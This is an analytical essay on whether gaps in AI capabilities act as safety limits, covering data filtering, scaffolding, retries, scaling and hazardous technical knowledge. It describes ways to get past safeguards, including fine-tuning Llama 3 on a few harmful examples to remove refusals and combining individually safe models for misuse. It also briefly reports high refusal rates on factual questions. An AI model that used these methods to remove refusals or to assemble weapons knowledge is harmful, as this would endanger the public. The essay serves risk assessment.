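Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, asked whether quality filters still help when computing power is plentiful. They took random samples of Common Crawl, from 670 million to 10 billion tokens, and trained models of 15 million to 7 billion parameters on them, often going over the same text many times. On the smallest sample, they compared the raw text with five filtered versions:

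| Filter | Share of tokens kept |
|---|---|
| Keeps pages with at least two occurrences of common English words such as "the" | 50.4% |
| Drops pages that repeat themselves | 45.3% |
| Keeps pages in English | 28.2% |
| RefinedWeb, which combines these and similar rules | 13% |
| DCLM-Baseline, which also removes duplicates and scores quality | 2.1% |

The researchers judged each model by how well it predicted text from three cleaner collections. For the smallest model, training on raw text seemed unlikely ever to work as well as training on four of the five filtered versions. For models with 330 million parameters or more, it worked better than all five after enough training. Sufficiently large models even benefited from extra documents whose words had been shuffled, presumably because words such as "France" and "Paris" still appeared together.

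Raw text needs more computation to overtake RefinedWeb as the amount of text grows. For a model with a billion parameters, this took about one pass over the 670-million-token sample, three passes over 2 billion tokens and ten over 10 billion. Larger models needed fewer passes. Extrapolating to a 240-trillion-token version of Common Crawl, Mohri and colleagues projected that raw text would come out ahead at around 10³⁰ FLOP (floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps of training). They put the largest pretraining runs so far at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 2,000 times less, and cite a forecast of 10²⁹ by 2030.

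The exact threshold is very uncertain because it is extrapolated from 10 billion tokens to 24,000 times as many, and because the experiments left out the later stages of training that commercial models go through. The direction of the result is better supported, since it held when the researchers varied both the sample and the models.

The five filters can accidentally remove parts of a subject, though none was designed to target one. A table of measurements may contain too few common words to pass, and a technical manual in Russian fails the English filter whatever it is about. Mohri and colleagues didn't measure how much rare technical material is lost this way. A developer who stopped filtering for quality would let this material back in, and would have a commercial reason to stop that was unrelated to the subject. Keeping hazardous documents out would then require a filter designed to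 detect them.

### Visible gaps that lasted for years

The history of ARC-AGI-1, the original grid puzzles from 2019, counts against any simple commercial explanation. The first public competition, in 2020, drew 913 teams, and the winner solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles. In 2024 the organisers offered more than $1 million in prizes, and the best score rose from 33% to 55.5%. *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024) still described the benchmark as unbeaten after five years.

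The foundation's explanation is that developers were improving models mainly by pretraining them on more text, which did little for puzzles unlike anything in the text. Scores rose once developers had models that reason step by step before answering. If that explanation is right, publicity and prize money couldn't close the gap until someone found a method that worked. Developers also may not have tried very hard, since a million dollars is small compared with their budgets and they began to advertise ARC-AGI scores only later. The lack of a working method and limited effort probably both contributed.

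Developers' lack of interest is a weaker explanation for why models still hallucinate, or state falsehoods as fact. Users have complained about hallucination since the first chatbots, and it makes models less useful to nearly every business that buys them. Developers therefore have strong reasons to fix it, but they haven't finished. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that OpenAI's own launch post gave GPT-6 Astra a hallucination rate of 4.2%.

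Other gaps may last because fixing them costs more than it earns. Chollet and colleagues think this is true of many tasks AI could already learn, and they expect the number to shrink as costs fall. The poor results on questions about everyday culture in Ethiopia may be an example, though a single measurement can't show how fast that gap is closing.

Developers fix the gaps they notice only when they know how and the fix is worth the money. The remaining gaps are still poor safety limits, because a new training method or a fall in prices can close them, and someone relying on a gap has no control over either.

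### When a harmful skill has a legitimate twin

Legitimate customers don't pay for help with an attack, but they often pay for something very similar.

In cybersecurity, the skills needed for defense and attack are almost the same. Defenders need to find flaws in software, and one way to prove that a flaw is serious is to write an exploit, a program that takes advantage of it. OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra advertised a score of 100% on ExploitBench, a test of this ability. The software developer Simon Willison notes that GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 78.5%, and that the score on another test, ExploitGym, rose from 30.3% to 42.4%. OpenAI is selling the dangerous skill itself, for defensive use, so there is little reason to expect it to stay weak.

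It is less clear whether developers will close the gaps in biology. Companies pay for help with designing experiments and analysing genetic data, and some of this help would also be useful to someone with harmful aims. But skills don't always transfer, even between neighbouring subjects. One founder told Barber and Denain that interest in mathematics tasks may be declining, partly because practice on them transfers less well to other abilities. A harmful project may also include steps that no legitimate laboratory has reason to carry out, and a model could stay bad at those while improving at the other steps.

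How much protection a remaining gap offers depends on which steps a person needs help with. If a model can do all the ordinary laboratory planning and is weak at only one unusual step, the weakness stops only people who can't learn about that step another way. Models are most likely to stay weak at harmful skills that overlap very little with paid work, and such skills are becoming rarer because the market for expert training data is growing.

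## How do people get past a gap without repairing it?

Some weaknesses may never be worth paying to fix. They can still fail as safety limits, because the person using the model can often supply what it lacks. For example, if a model can't multiply large numbers, the user can do the multiplication with a calculator.

### The model is only one part of the system

People usually use a model inside a scaffold, also called a harness, which is software that connects the model to tools, selects its input text and runs it repeatedly until the task is finished. They also add documents, other models and their own knowledge. Harm depends on what this whole system can do, so a gap in the model limits harm only if the system has the same gap.

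Changing the setup around a model can greatly raise its score without changing its weights. On the ARC-AGI-3 games, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, at its low reasoning setting, scored 17.5% with the standard setup and 98.0% with one that kept its earlier reasoning, according to ARC Prize.

The same point applies to tasks with several steps. In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026), an economic theory of automation, a run of steps done by AI succeeds only if every step does, but a firm can give any single step to a person. Suppose a task has ten steps, and a model succeeds at nine of them 99% of the time but always fails at the seventh. Working alone, it never finishes:

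0.99⁹ × 0 = 0

Now suppose the user can get the seventh step done another way, with a program or a colleague's help, and that this works 90% of the time:

0.99⁹ × 0.9 ≈ 0.82

Suppose a model reliably does nine of a task's ten steps but always fails at the other. This gap blocks the task only if the failed step has no substitute. With a good substitute, the user finishes more often than with a model that succeeds at each step 90% of the time, which would complete all ten steps only 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰) if the steps succeed or fail independently. To use the substitute, the user has to notice which step went wrong, which is difficult if the bad output looks plausible.

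### Measuring workarounds in training compute

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) proposes a common unit for comparing workarounds. It reviews published techniques for improving a model after its initial training and estimates how much extra training compute would have produced the same improvement. If a model trained with compute C does as well with the technique as a model trained with compute C′ does without it, the compute-equivalent gain is C′ / C. For example, Toolformer, a 6.7-billion-parameter model with access to a calculator and a search engine, beat GPT-3 on mathematics benchmarks. GPT-3 took about 20 times as much compute to train, so the gain was more than 20.

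Most of the techniques had a gain above 5, but the gains varied widely with the task:

| Workaround | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Calculator, search engine and other tools (Toolformer) | 1 (no gain) to over 20 | about 0.1% |
| Retrieving similar text from a database | almost none to 43 | under 3.3% |
| Worked examples in the prompt | about 2 to over 26 | none |
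| Picking the best of 100 attempts with a trained checker | over 26 | about 0.05% |
| Fine-tuning on a larger model's answers | about 10 | about 2.5% |
| Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific text | about 5 to over 67 | about 10% |

These are rough historical estimates. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own, and they warn that researchers tend to report the benchmarks on which their technique does best. A very large gain may only mean that extra training barely helps with the task, and the ratio is meaningless if an unaided model can't do the task at any size.

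These problems are too small to account for the difference in cost. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate of around $50 million for the compute used to train GPT-4. One per cent of that is $500,000. They estimate that teaching a model to use a web browser takes 0.01%, or $5,000. Even with labour costs added, far more people can afford these sums than can afford to train a leading model, and some of them will get abilities out of today's model that its developer expected only from a much larger one.

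### What each workaround supplies

When a model can't reliably carry out an exact procedure, such as adding a column of figures or counting letters, it can use a calculator or a program instead. It still has to recognise that it needs the tool and set up the problem correctly. Toolformer had a translation tool but showed no significant improvement at translation, and its smaller versions struggled to learn to use tools at all.

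Retrieved documents fill gaps in knowledge, including facts that a model has stored but can't recall. They help less when nobody has written the answer down. On *Humanity's Last Exam*, 2,500 questions at the frontier of human knowledge, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored 56.8% by reasoning alone. With web search and the ability to run code, it scored 64.7%, which closed less than a fifth of the gap between its first score and a perfect one. The testers had blocked sites known to discuss the exam, so the model had to find evidence for an answer instead of looking it up.

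Worked examples in the prompt help when a model has the ability but misjudges what the user wants. In early tests on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, a 6.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 given examples did better than the 175-billion-parameter version without them. On some other benchmarks, adding examples helped only as much as doubling the compute. The user also needs correct examples, and a newcomer to a subject may not be able to write or recognize them.

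A second model can do the step the first one fails at, or check the first one's work. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2025) showed that people can misuse models in combination even when each is safe on its own. Extra checkers add less than their number suggests, because models tend to make the same mistakes. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) cites a measurement in which the errors of nine models acting as judges overlapped so much that the nine were worth only about two independent votes.

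Light fine-tuning can fill a gap in a skill or subject if someone has suitable training examples. Orca, a model with 13 billion parameters, roughly matched ChatGPT on a broad range of tests after training on explanations written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. This method requires a stronger model to learn from, so it can't improve the best existing model. The user also needs the model's weights or a provider that offers fine-tuning. A developer who filters a subject out of the training data is trying to make it harder to fill the gap this way.

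### What scaffolding adds now

More recent studies keep the model fixed and change only the software around it. *PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026) added a complete, searchable log of every move and its result to agents that could already read files and run code. On the public ARC-AGI-3 games, the log raised scores by an average of 18 percentage points across three leading models. It helped most clearly in games where a player can't work out the rules from the current board and has to remember what happened earlier.

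The user may not even have to build the tools. When ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra with the PRO-LONG software, the model wrote its own tools for each game. For a maze with guards, it first wrote a program to find paths, then others to handle combat and predict the guards' patrols.

Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, ran five models with three scaffolds on 139 everyday research tasks that involve browsing the web and reading files. On the harder tasks, the choice of scaffold changed the accuracy of Claude Opus 4.7 by 28 points, or by 14 if runs affected by a software fault are counted as failures instead of left out. One of the scaffolds also came with different tools, which may explain some of the difference. For GPT-5.5, the choice of scaffold made a difference of only 4 to 6 points. Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on their scaffolds, but the strongest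 Anthropic model gained the most from structured scaffolds on the harder tasks.

Other comparisons found smaller effects. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that switching scaffolds changed scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, by up to 11% for GPT-5 and 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev tested two models with three scaffolds on 50 programming tasks. Each model's success rate varied by no more than 8 points between scaffolds, although tokens used per solved task varied by up to a factor of 40.

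The size of the effect probably depends on what the scaffold adds. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of eleven coding agents, suggests as a rough guide that most of the gain in completed tasks comes from a few basic components, such as a way to run commands and edit files. Vats and Golev compared harnesses that already had the basics, so they were mostly measuring refinements. Fox and colleagues gave their agents a memory they had lacked, on tasks that needed one.

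Scaffolds might also help simply by making a model compute for longer. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) found that scaffolding still helps GPT-5.6 Sol, but could not determine how much of the benefit comes from extra computation. Extra computation can't explain most of the benefit in the tests of Astra, because the setup that kept the model's reasoning used 49% fewer tokens on the games the model solved with both setups.

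Davidson and colleagues advised developers to treat any measurement of a dangerous capability as a lower bound and to act before the measured level becomes worrying. The recent results support that advice, since a test with one scaffold may not show what the same model can do with another.

### Trying again

A user can also just ask again. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a second attempt may succeed where the first one failed. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability s, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

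1 − (1 − s)ⁿ

When s, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, is 1%, a user who makes 300 attempts has about a 95% chance of at least one success. If s is only 0.1%, that chance falls to 26%, and the user needs about 3,000 attempts to reach 95%.

Repeated attempts can reveal much ability that a single attempt misses. In *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026), a model with 7 billion parameters solved 51.8% of the easier problems with a single answer. When it made 16 attempts at each problem, it solved 89.9% of the problems at least once.

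The formula gives too high a figure when attempts tend to succeed or fail together. Suppose a model solves a tenth of its tasks 10% of the time and never solves the others, so that it succeeds in 1% of attempts overall. After 300 attempts at each task, it will have solved about 10% of the tasks, but the formula gives 95%. Bay and Yearick prove that such variation always makes the true figure lower than the formula's. In the data they analysed, repeated attempts at the same mathematics problem were almost independent, and nearly all the correlation came from some problems being harder than others. The formula is therefore reasonable for someone who knows the success rate on their own task, but misleading if they use a benchmark average instead.

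More attempts may also fail to produce a missing idea. In *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026), agents worked on improving other models. Spending more tokens helped with easier tasks, but when a task needed a strategy the agent hadn't started with, the agent mostly refined the one it had.

Someone also has to recognise the successful attempt. Bay and Yearick examined 256 attempts by a small Llama model at each of 500 mathematics problems. At least one attempt was correct for 88% of the problems, but the most common answer was correct for only 45%, a figure that hardly changed after about 64 attempts. A user who can check answers reliably could therefore approach 88%, rather than the 45% that comes from choosing the most common answer.

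A check that accepts even a small share of wrong answers can leave a user with mostly wrong ones. In 300 attempts with a 1% success rate, a user can expect three right answers and 297 wrong ones. If the check accepts every right answer and 5% of the wrong ones, about 15 wrong answers also pass, so only about one in six accepted answers is right. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) cites earlier work on programming tasks, which found that tests limit the benefit of trying again when they accept wrong code, and that the best number of attempts is often small. Automatic checking is relatively easy in software, but METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports that project maintainers would reject many of the code changes that pass a benchmark's tests.

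Failures can be expensive, too. Three hundred answers from a chatbot may cost very little, but testing each one in a laboratory at $1,000 a time would cost $300,000. Some failures also prevent further attempts. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of succeeding and a 2% chance of making the provider close the user's account. The chance of succeeding before the account closes is at most 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.02), or one in three, however many attempts the user makes. Someone running an open-weight model would not face this limit.

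## Does making models larger close gaps by itself?

A gap can close even if no developer deliberately fixes it and no user works around it. Developers keep training larger models, with more parameters and more computation, to improve the skills customers want, and this may also reduce other weaknesses.

Rare facts are the best-studied case. They are also the most relevant one if hazardous technical details are rare in web text.

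### Counting the documents behind a fact

A model answers a factual question more reliably when more of its training documents are relevant to that question. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, showed this by counting the documents that mention both the subject of a question and its answer. For a question about where the poet Dante was born, they counted every document that mentions both Dante and Florence. The count is rough because it includes some irrelevant documents. When they read one matched document for each of 300 questions, a third contained the answer and another 27% had some relevant information.

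BLOOM-176B is an open-weight model with 176 billion parameters, and its training text was public. It answered 25% of trivia questions correctly when about 10 documents in that text were relevant, and more than 55% when about 10,000 were. On questions with over 100,000 relevant documents, it was more than four times as accurate as the version with 560 million parameters.

People who could see the background text did best on the questions about rare facts, which suggests that those questions are not inherently harder. Kandpal and colleagues also retrained a model with 4.8 billion parameters after deleting the training documents relevant to a sample of questions. Accuracy dropped significantly on the questions that had lost many documents, so how often a fact appears in the training data seems to be a cause of the difference in accuracy.

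For questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents, each tenfold increase in size raised BLOOM's accuracy by roughly the same number of points. Extrapolating this trend, Kandpal and colleagues estimated that a BLOOM model would need over 10¹⁸ parameters, almost six million times as many as BLOOM-176B, to match people or a strong system trained for the task. They didn't expect more web text to help much either, because facts that were rare in one training dataset were mostly rare in the other four too, even though the datasets were collected in different ways. In 2022, it seemed that no foreseeable growth in models would close this gap.

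### What current models know without search

*SimpleQA Verified* (2025) is a set of 1,000 short factual questions, originally chosen because they were difficult for GPT-4. Without search, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 54.5% correctly and its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, answered 72.1%, according to Google DeepMind (2025). With search and other tools, models get nearly all of them right.

The testing company Artificial Analysis runs a harder test of specialist facts in fields such as law, health and engineering. Gemini 3 Pro once had the best accuracy, at 56%, and Claude Fable 5.1 later raised the record to 67%. In October 2026 the company removed the questions that had become too easy, and Fable 5.1 still scores 68% on the new version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*.

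Some differences between models reflect how readily they decline to answer rather than gaps in their knowledge. Epoch AI found that Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to answer 82% of SimpleQA Verified questions, while Gemini 3.1 Pro declined 2%. Epoch AI now tells models that there is no penalty for a wrong guess, which cut the average rate of declining from 15% to under 1%.

None of these models is likely to have anywhere near 10¹⁸ parameters. Companies rarely disclose model sizes, but *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) estimates them from how accurately each model answers questions about obscure facts. Its estimate for GPT-5.5, one of the highest, is about 5 trillion parameters, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 15 trillion. Even 15 trillion is more than 60,000 times smaller than the 10¹⁸ parameters the extrapolation required.

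This doesn't quite refute the extrapolation, because the questions differ. Nobody selected the SimpleQA questions by counting documents, and some may concern facts that many web pages mention. Kandpal and colleagues also used a demanding standard, comparing models with people who had the relevant text in front of them. But their estimate is a poor guide to how long a knowledge gap will last, because it extended a line far beyond the data and described models that answered without reasoning first.

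Size still strongly affects how many obscure facts a model knows. Li wrote or collected 1,400 questions at seven levels of obscurity and compared 93 open-weight models of known size, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. Each tenfold increase in size added about 16 percentage points to a model's score. Among models of the same size, those from 2026 knew about as many obscure facts as those from 2023. By contrast, Li cites an estimate that the model size needed for a given level of reasoning skill halves every three and a half months. A small model that runs on a laptop may therefore become much better at reasoning and still not know rare facts, unless its user connects it to a search engine.

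### How many facts fit in a model

Researchers can express the effect of size in bits, where one bit is the information in a yes-or-no answer. A founding year that could be any of about 500 takes 9 bits, because 2⁹ = 512. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models* (Yuanzhi Li, not the author of the obscure questions), trained models on invented biographies and measured how much they stored:

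storage capacity = number of parameters × bits per parameter

Models stored about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, in any wording, and about 1 bit when it appeared 100 times. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters can hold 14 billion bits, which Allen-Zhu and Li estimate is more than all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English textbooks.

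Web text is less favourable training data than invented biographies. When seven of every eight training tokens were junk, the capacity for useful facts seen 100 times fell by a factor of 20, to roughly 0.05 bits per parameter. Suppose a technical field consists of a million facts of 50 bits each, or 50 million bits. At 0.05 bits per parameter, a 7-billion-parameter model can hold 350 million bits of useful knowledge, so the field would take up a seventh of its capacity. A 405-billion-parameter model can hold about 20 billion bits, so the field would take up about 0.25%.

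So an entire specialist field takes up little of a large model's capacity, and learning is probably limited more by how often the model sees each detail in training. If a detail appears on ten web pages and the developer trains on those pages four times, the model sees it only 40 times. Allen-Zhu and Li's main results don't cover so few exposures, but BLOOM's 25% accuracy on facts with about ten relevant documents suggests that models learn some of these details.

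Developers can also make up for rarity without a larger model. With 1,000 exposures instead of 100, junk text reduced capacity by a factor of only 1.3. Marking the useful text with a special token, much as a web address marks a page as coming from Wikipedia, cut the loss at 100 exposures from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2. These results come from a simplified setting. Li found that newer models of a given size contain no more knowledge than older ones, which suggests that developers haven't yet gained much from such methods in practice.

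### Chemistry questions in Llama models

The trend also holds for knowledge related to weapons. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) tested Meta's open-weight Llama 3 models on the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a set of nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions. The questions are harmless in themselves but cover knowledge close to what an attacker would need in biology, chemistry or computer security. On the chemistry questions, where guessing would score 25%, accuracy rose from 40% for the model with 1 billion parameters to 73% for the one with 405 billion.

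A model that knows the answers may still refuse to help. Dombrowski and colleagues therefore also gave the models openly harmful requests and recorded how often they complied. They define a model's effective dangerous capability as

accuracy on the proxy questions × rate of compliance with harmful requests

They calculated this for the models as Meta released them, and again after fine-tuning them on just 51 harmful requests with compliant answers. These are the results for chemistry:

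| Llama 3 model | Accuracy as released | Compliance: released → fine-tuned | Accuracy × compliance: released → fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 40% | 3% → 55% | 0.01 → 0.22 |
| 3 billion | 46% | 5% → 63% | 0.02 → 0.29 |
| 8 billion | 53% | 2% → 75% | 0.01 → 0.41 |
| 70 billion (version 3.3) | 65% | 21% → 82% | 0.14 → 0.53 |
| 405 billion | 73% | 6% → 86% | 0.04 → 0.64 |

Fine-tuning changed accuracy by no more than two points, so it removed the refusals without adding knowledge. The released 405-billion-parameter model scores only 0.04 because it refuses, and a little retraining removes that protection. The smallest model is weak even when it complies. This incidental gap is smaller in the larger models, although Meta presumably never tried to teach them weapons chemistry.

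The measure is crude. The score after fine-tuning roughly triples from the smallest model to the largest, but part of that increase comes from higher compliance. Multiplying compliance by accuracy also assumes that a model is as accurate on harmful requests as on the harmless proxy questions. Dombrowski and colleagues note that if models are less accurate on the harmful ones, the score overstates the danger. The models also come from three different releases, so they may differ in more than size. The best-supported part of the result is the rise in accuracy, about 13 points per tenfold increase in size. That is close to what Li found for obscure facts in general, and Dombrowski and colleagues saw a similar pattern in Alibaba's Qwen models.

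### Tasks that got worse with size

Some weaknesses get worse as models get larger, at least for a while. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, 2023) reports on a public contest that found 11 tasks on which larger models do worse. In one, called hindsight neglect, the model must judge whether a bet was worth taking. The prompt gives examples in which every bet with good odds won and every bet with bad odds lost, then describes a bet with good odds that lost. The right answer is that the bet was worth taking, but the examples also fit the simpler rule that a bet was worth taking if it won. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) uses this task to illustrate how larger models can become more confident in a wrong answer.

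McKenzie identifies four likely causes of inverse scaling. Models may repeat memorised text instead of following the prompt, imitate bad patterns in their training data, solve an easier task in place of the real one, or follow examples that are correct but misleading. None of these causes involves the larger model lacking knowledge that the smaller one has.

*Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) tested larger models and found that performance on six of the eleven tasks stopped declining and began to improve again. With one worked example in the prompt, all eleven trends became either U-shaped or flat. When the prompt also showed intermediate reasoning, performance on many of the U-shaped tasks improved with size without declining first. McKenzie also mentions tasks on which models got better with size and then worse.

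Newer models still show inverse scaling. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) finds that larger models do worse on 115 problems from standard benchmarks. Llama models with 2 to 13 billion parameters scored 48–68% on them, and those with 70 to 405 billion scored 41–54%. The study picked these problems because they showed the pattern, so some of the difference may be chance. When the models had to answer briefly, the larger ones did better. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) describes tasks on which models do worse when they reason for longer.

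A weakness that grows with model size won't stop a determined user if one example in the prompt can reverse it. The known cases involve distraction and bad habits, and none of these studies shows larger models losing technical knowledge.

### What size can and cannot supply

A larger model can hold facts that a smaller one learned too weakly to use. Calderon and colleagues tested Google's Gemma 3 models on facts from Wikipedia and found that far fewer were missing from the larger models' weights. Recall failures fell less, so they made up a growing share of the remaining errors. The strongest models they tested stored rare facts almost as often as popular ones, but the gap in recall was larger, with rare facts harder to recall. Reasoning before answering narrowed that gap.

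A larger model may also be better at working out things that no document states. If the training text gives the general rule and the particular conditions, a capable model can combine them, just as a chemist can use an unfamiliar compound's structure to predict how it will behave. A model can get better at combining scattered facts without learning any new ones. It is therefore hard to conclude that a model lacks a piece of knowledge just because nobody has written it down.

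Some facts can't be inferred from others, though. Li gives the example of a student hacking contest at a Chinese university, which began in 2014. A model that didn't see that date in training has to guess it. The same is true of an unpublished measurement or the setting that made one laboratory's equipment work. Across 30 pairs of models, Li found that reasoning raised accuracy by 2.3 points on average but gave no benefit on the most obscure questions. If a fact is recorded nowhere in the training data and can't be inferred, adding parameters won't supply it, and it has to come from a search, an experiment or a person who knows it.

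This is the only kind of gap that size alone can't close. It covers only some rare knowledge, because a larger model may learn a fact that appears on just ten web pages.

### How a slow trend crosses a threshold

A gain of 16 points for every tenfold increase in size sounds gradual enough to give plenty of warning. But that figure is an average over questions of very different difficulty. Li describes accuracy at each level of obscurity with an S-shaped curve:

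accuracy = L / (1 + e^(−k(log N − m)))

Here N is the number of parameters, L is the highest accuracy the curve reaches, k is its steepness, and m marks the size at which accuracy is halfway to L. Accuracy stays near zero while a model is much too small, climbs quickly around the midpoint and then levels off. On the third of the seven levels, models with fewer than a billion parameters scored close to zero, and the largest open-weight models scored up to 97%. The average of seven such curves with different midpoints is close to a straight line.

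Li's method exaggerates the steps somewhat. It assigned each question to a level according to which of six reference models could answer it, and dropped the roughly 15% of questions that a smaller reference model answered correctly and a larger one didn't. But whatever the method, an average over many subjects can rise smoothly while knowledge of one subject goes from useless to useful within a single step in model size.

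The change is sharper still for tasks that need several facts at once. Suppose a task requires ten facts. If the model recalls each one independently with probability p, it recalls all ten with probability p¹⁰. If two tenfold increases in size raise p from 54% to 70% and then to 86%, the chance of success rises from 0.2% to 3% and then to 22%. Someone who tested only the whole task would see almost nothing at the first two sizes and a working capability at the third.

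Developers also release models in only a few sizes. In the Llama 3 family that Dombrowski and colleagues tested, the next size after 8 billion parameters is 70 billion, so users never see what happens in between. A threshold anywhere in that range would look like a sudden jump.

Testing the ten facts separately would have given earlier warning, because p was already above half in the smallest model. A user who can look up the missing facts doesn't have to wait for a larger model.

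## Is hazardous technical knowledge too rare in web text for models to learn?

Many of the important details about weapons that could kill thousands of people may be absent from public text or hard to find there. Governments keep some of them secret, others are scattered across the technical literature, and experienced workers have never written the rest down. If so, a model trained on public text would not learn them, however large it was. Because one missing detail can make a whole project fail, even a few gaps in the model's knowledge could make it nearly useless to an attacker.

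Of the accidental gaps in AI capabilities, missing hazardous technical knowledge is probably the best candidate for a safety limit. Few customers would pay to close this gap, and making a model larger can't teach it a fact that is recorded nowhere and can't be inferred. How much hazardous knowledge fits that description depends on why it is rare.

### Four reasons why knowledge is rare

| Why the knowledge is rare | What could supply it to a model trained on text |
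|---|---|
| A government has classified it | A leak, or someone working it out again from public science |
| Only a few specialist papers state it | A larger model, more weight on scientific text, or a search engine |
| It is spread over many documents, and none states it whole | Inference across the documents |
| Practitioners know it but have never written it down | Experts who write it down, as far as words can express it |

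A large enough model will probably learn much of what is in specialist papers, and it may infer some of what scattered sources imply. It is much less likely to learn secret measurements or skills that nobody can describe.

Classification keeps a fact out of the training data only until somebody works it out independently. In *AI “Born Secret”?*, Zhang and Henderson recount two such cases. In 1976 John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate, designed an atomic bomb on paper from public information. Three years later the writer Howard Morland used interviews and other public material to piece together an account of how the hydrogen bomb works. Neither man built anything, and a design on paper may not work. Phillips wanted to show that governments had to guard plutonium more closely, because almost any intelligent person could produce a design. Secrecy should last longer when a fact comes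 from an experiment that only a government could run, since reasoning can't replace the measurement.

Facts in specialist papers are less well protected, because anyone with access to the papers can read them. BLOOM's results also suggested that a large model can learn some facts that appear in only about ten documents. Second Thoughts' *Tacit Knowledge* says that published protocols cover most of the relevant techniques in biology, and that the information has been available for decades.

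That essay nonetheless expresses scepticism about AI and bioweapons, on the grounds that the hard part is hands-on skill. A person can read how to do a procedure and still fail at it, much as a beginner can ruin bread with a good recipe. Some of this know-how is unwritten only because nobody bothered to record it, and developers already pay experts in many fields to write down their practical judgement. The rest is hard to put into words.

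Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that safety assessments rely too heavily on this barrier. They cite a Norwegian ultranationalist with no formal expertise who carried out complex chemical syntheses and made an explosive. They also report that three models from 2024 gave accurate guidance on a demanding laboratory task. The first case may not generalise, because people who tried and failed rarely become case studies. Accurate guidance also doesn't show that a beginner could follow it, and testing that would require trials with people.

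### Extra weight on scientific text

A fact can be rare on the web without being equally rare in training, because developers choose the mixture. Many finish pretraining on a richer mixture, with a larger share of scientific papers, textbooks, mathematics and code. Suppose scientific text makes up 1% of the tokens for the first nine-tenths of training and 20% for the last tenth. Its share of the whole is then

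0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 20% = 2.9%

A detail from a scientific paper that would have appeared 40 times in training at a constant 1% now appears about 116 times. Allen-Zhu and Li found that models store more when each fact appears more often, so this increase could meaningfully raise how much the model stores.

Developers give scientific papers more weight in the training data to make their models better at legitimate science. This also gives more weight to the hazardous details in those papers, whether or not anyone considered them.

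### Facts that no single document states

Treutlein and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, tested whether a model can learn a fact that its training documents imply together but none of them states. They gave five well-known cities code names such as "City 50337", then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on about 5,000 examples per city, each giving the distance or direction between the disguised city and a known one. One distance places the city on a circle, a second narrows it to the points where two circles cross, and a third usually identifies which point is the city. The known cities were all at least 2,000 kilometres away, so the model couldn't infer the location from a nearby city.

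Afterwards, the researchers asked the model what City 50337 was, without showing it any of the distances again or letting it reason step by step. It named the right city 56% of the time on average. It also gave the right local food a probability of 57% when the alternatives came from neighbouring countries, although the fine-tuning data never mentioned food.

Four other tasks tested the same ability without geography:

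- Models that had seen only the inputs and outputs of a hidden function, such as x + 14, could write out most of the simple functions but struggled with more complex ones. They could also run functions backwards. This looks like an exception to the reversal curse, and Treutlein and colleagues suggest that the models already knew how to invert functions in general.
- Some models saw individual flips of a coin that landed heads either 70% or 80% of the time. From the probabilities the models gave, the researchers could tell which coin 30 of 32 models had trained on. Telling the two coins apart with 90% confidence takes at least 122 flips.
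- When the hidden facts were the values of variables that could be 0 or 1, GPT-3.5 gave the correct values an average probability of 80%.
- When the data came from two unnamed functions mixed together, models did better than the baseline but still poorly.

GPT-3.5 did worse with up to 200 of the examples in its prompt than with thousands in its training data. This suggests that the models worked out the hidden facts during training rather than while answering. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks tried with both, though the two models may differ in more than size.

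The task in the experiment was much easier than inferring a weapon detail from web text. Every training example was a clue to one of a few hidden facts, whereas clues in web text are scattered among unrelated documents. GPT-3.5 also already knew a lot about Paris and only had to connect a new label to it. Treutlein and colleagues thought 2024 models were unlikely to do anything comparable with dangerous knowledge.

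The experiment was also harder than what a user faces now. A person who suspects that several papers contain the pieces of an answer can give them all to a current model and let it reason at length. The experiment excluded such reasoning, even in the comparison where the examples were in the prompt.

### Can unsafe ability arise from harmless data?

If models can infer what their documents only imply, a developer could remove every hazardous document and still end up with a hazardous model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) lists as an unsolved problem whether unsafe abilities can emerge in practice from data that has passed a filter. No theory predicts which abilities a leading model will gain from a given set of training data. The paper calls for experiments on realistic changes to training data, to find out how much harmless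 data it would take for unsafe abilities to emerge, what quality that data would need to be, and how the answer changes with scale.

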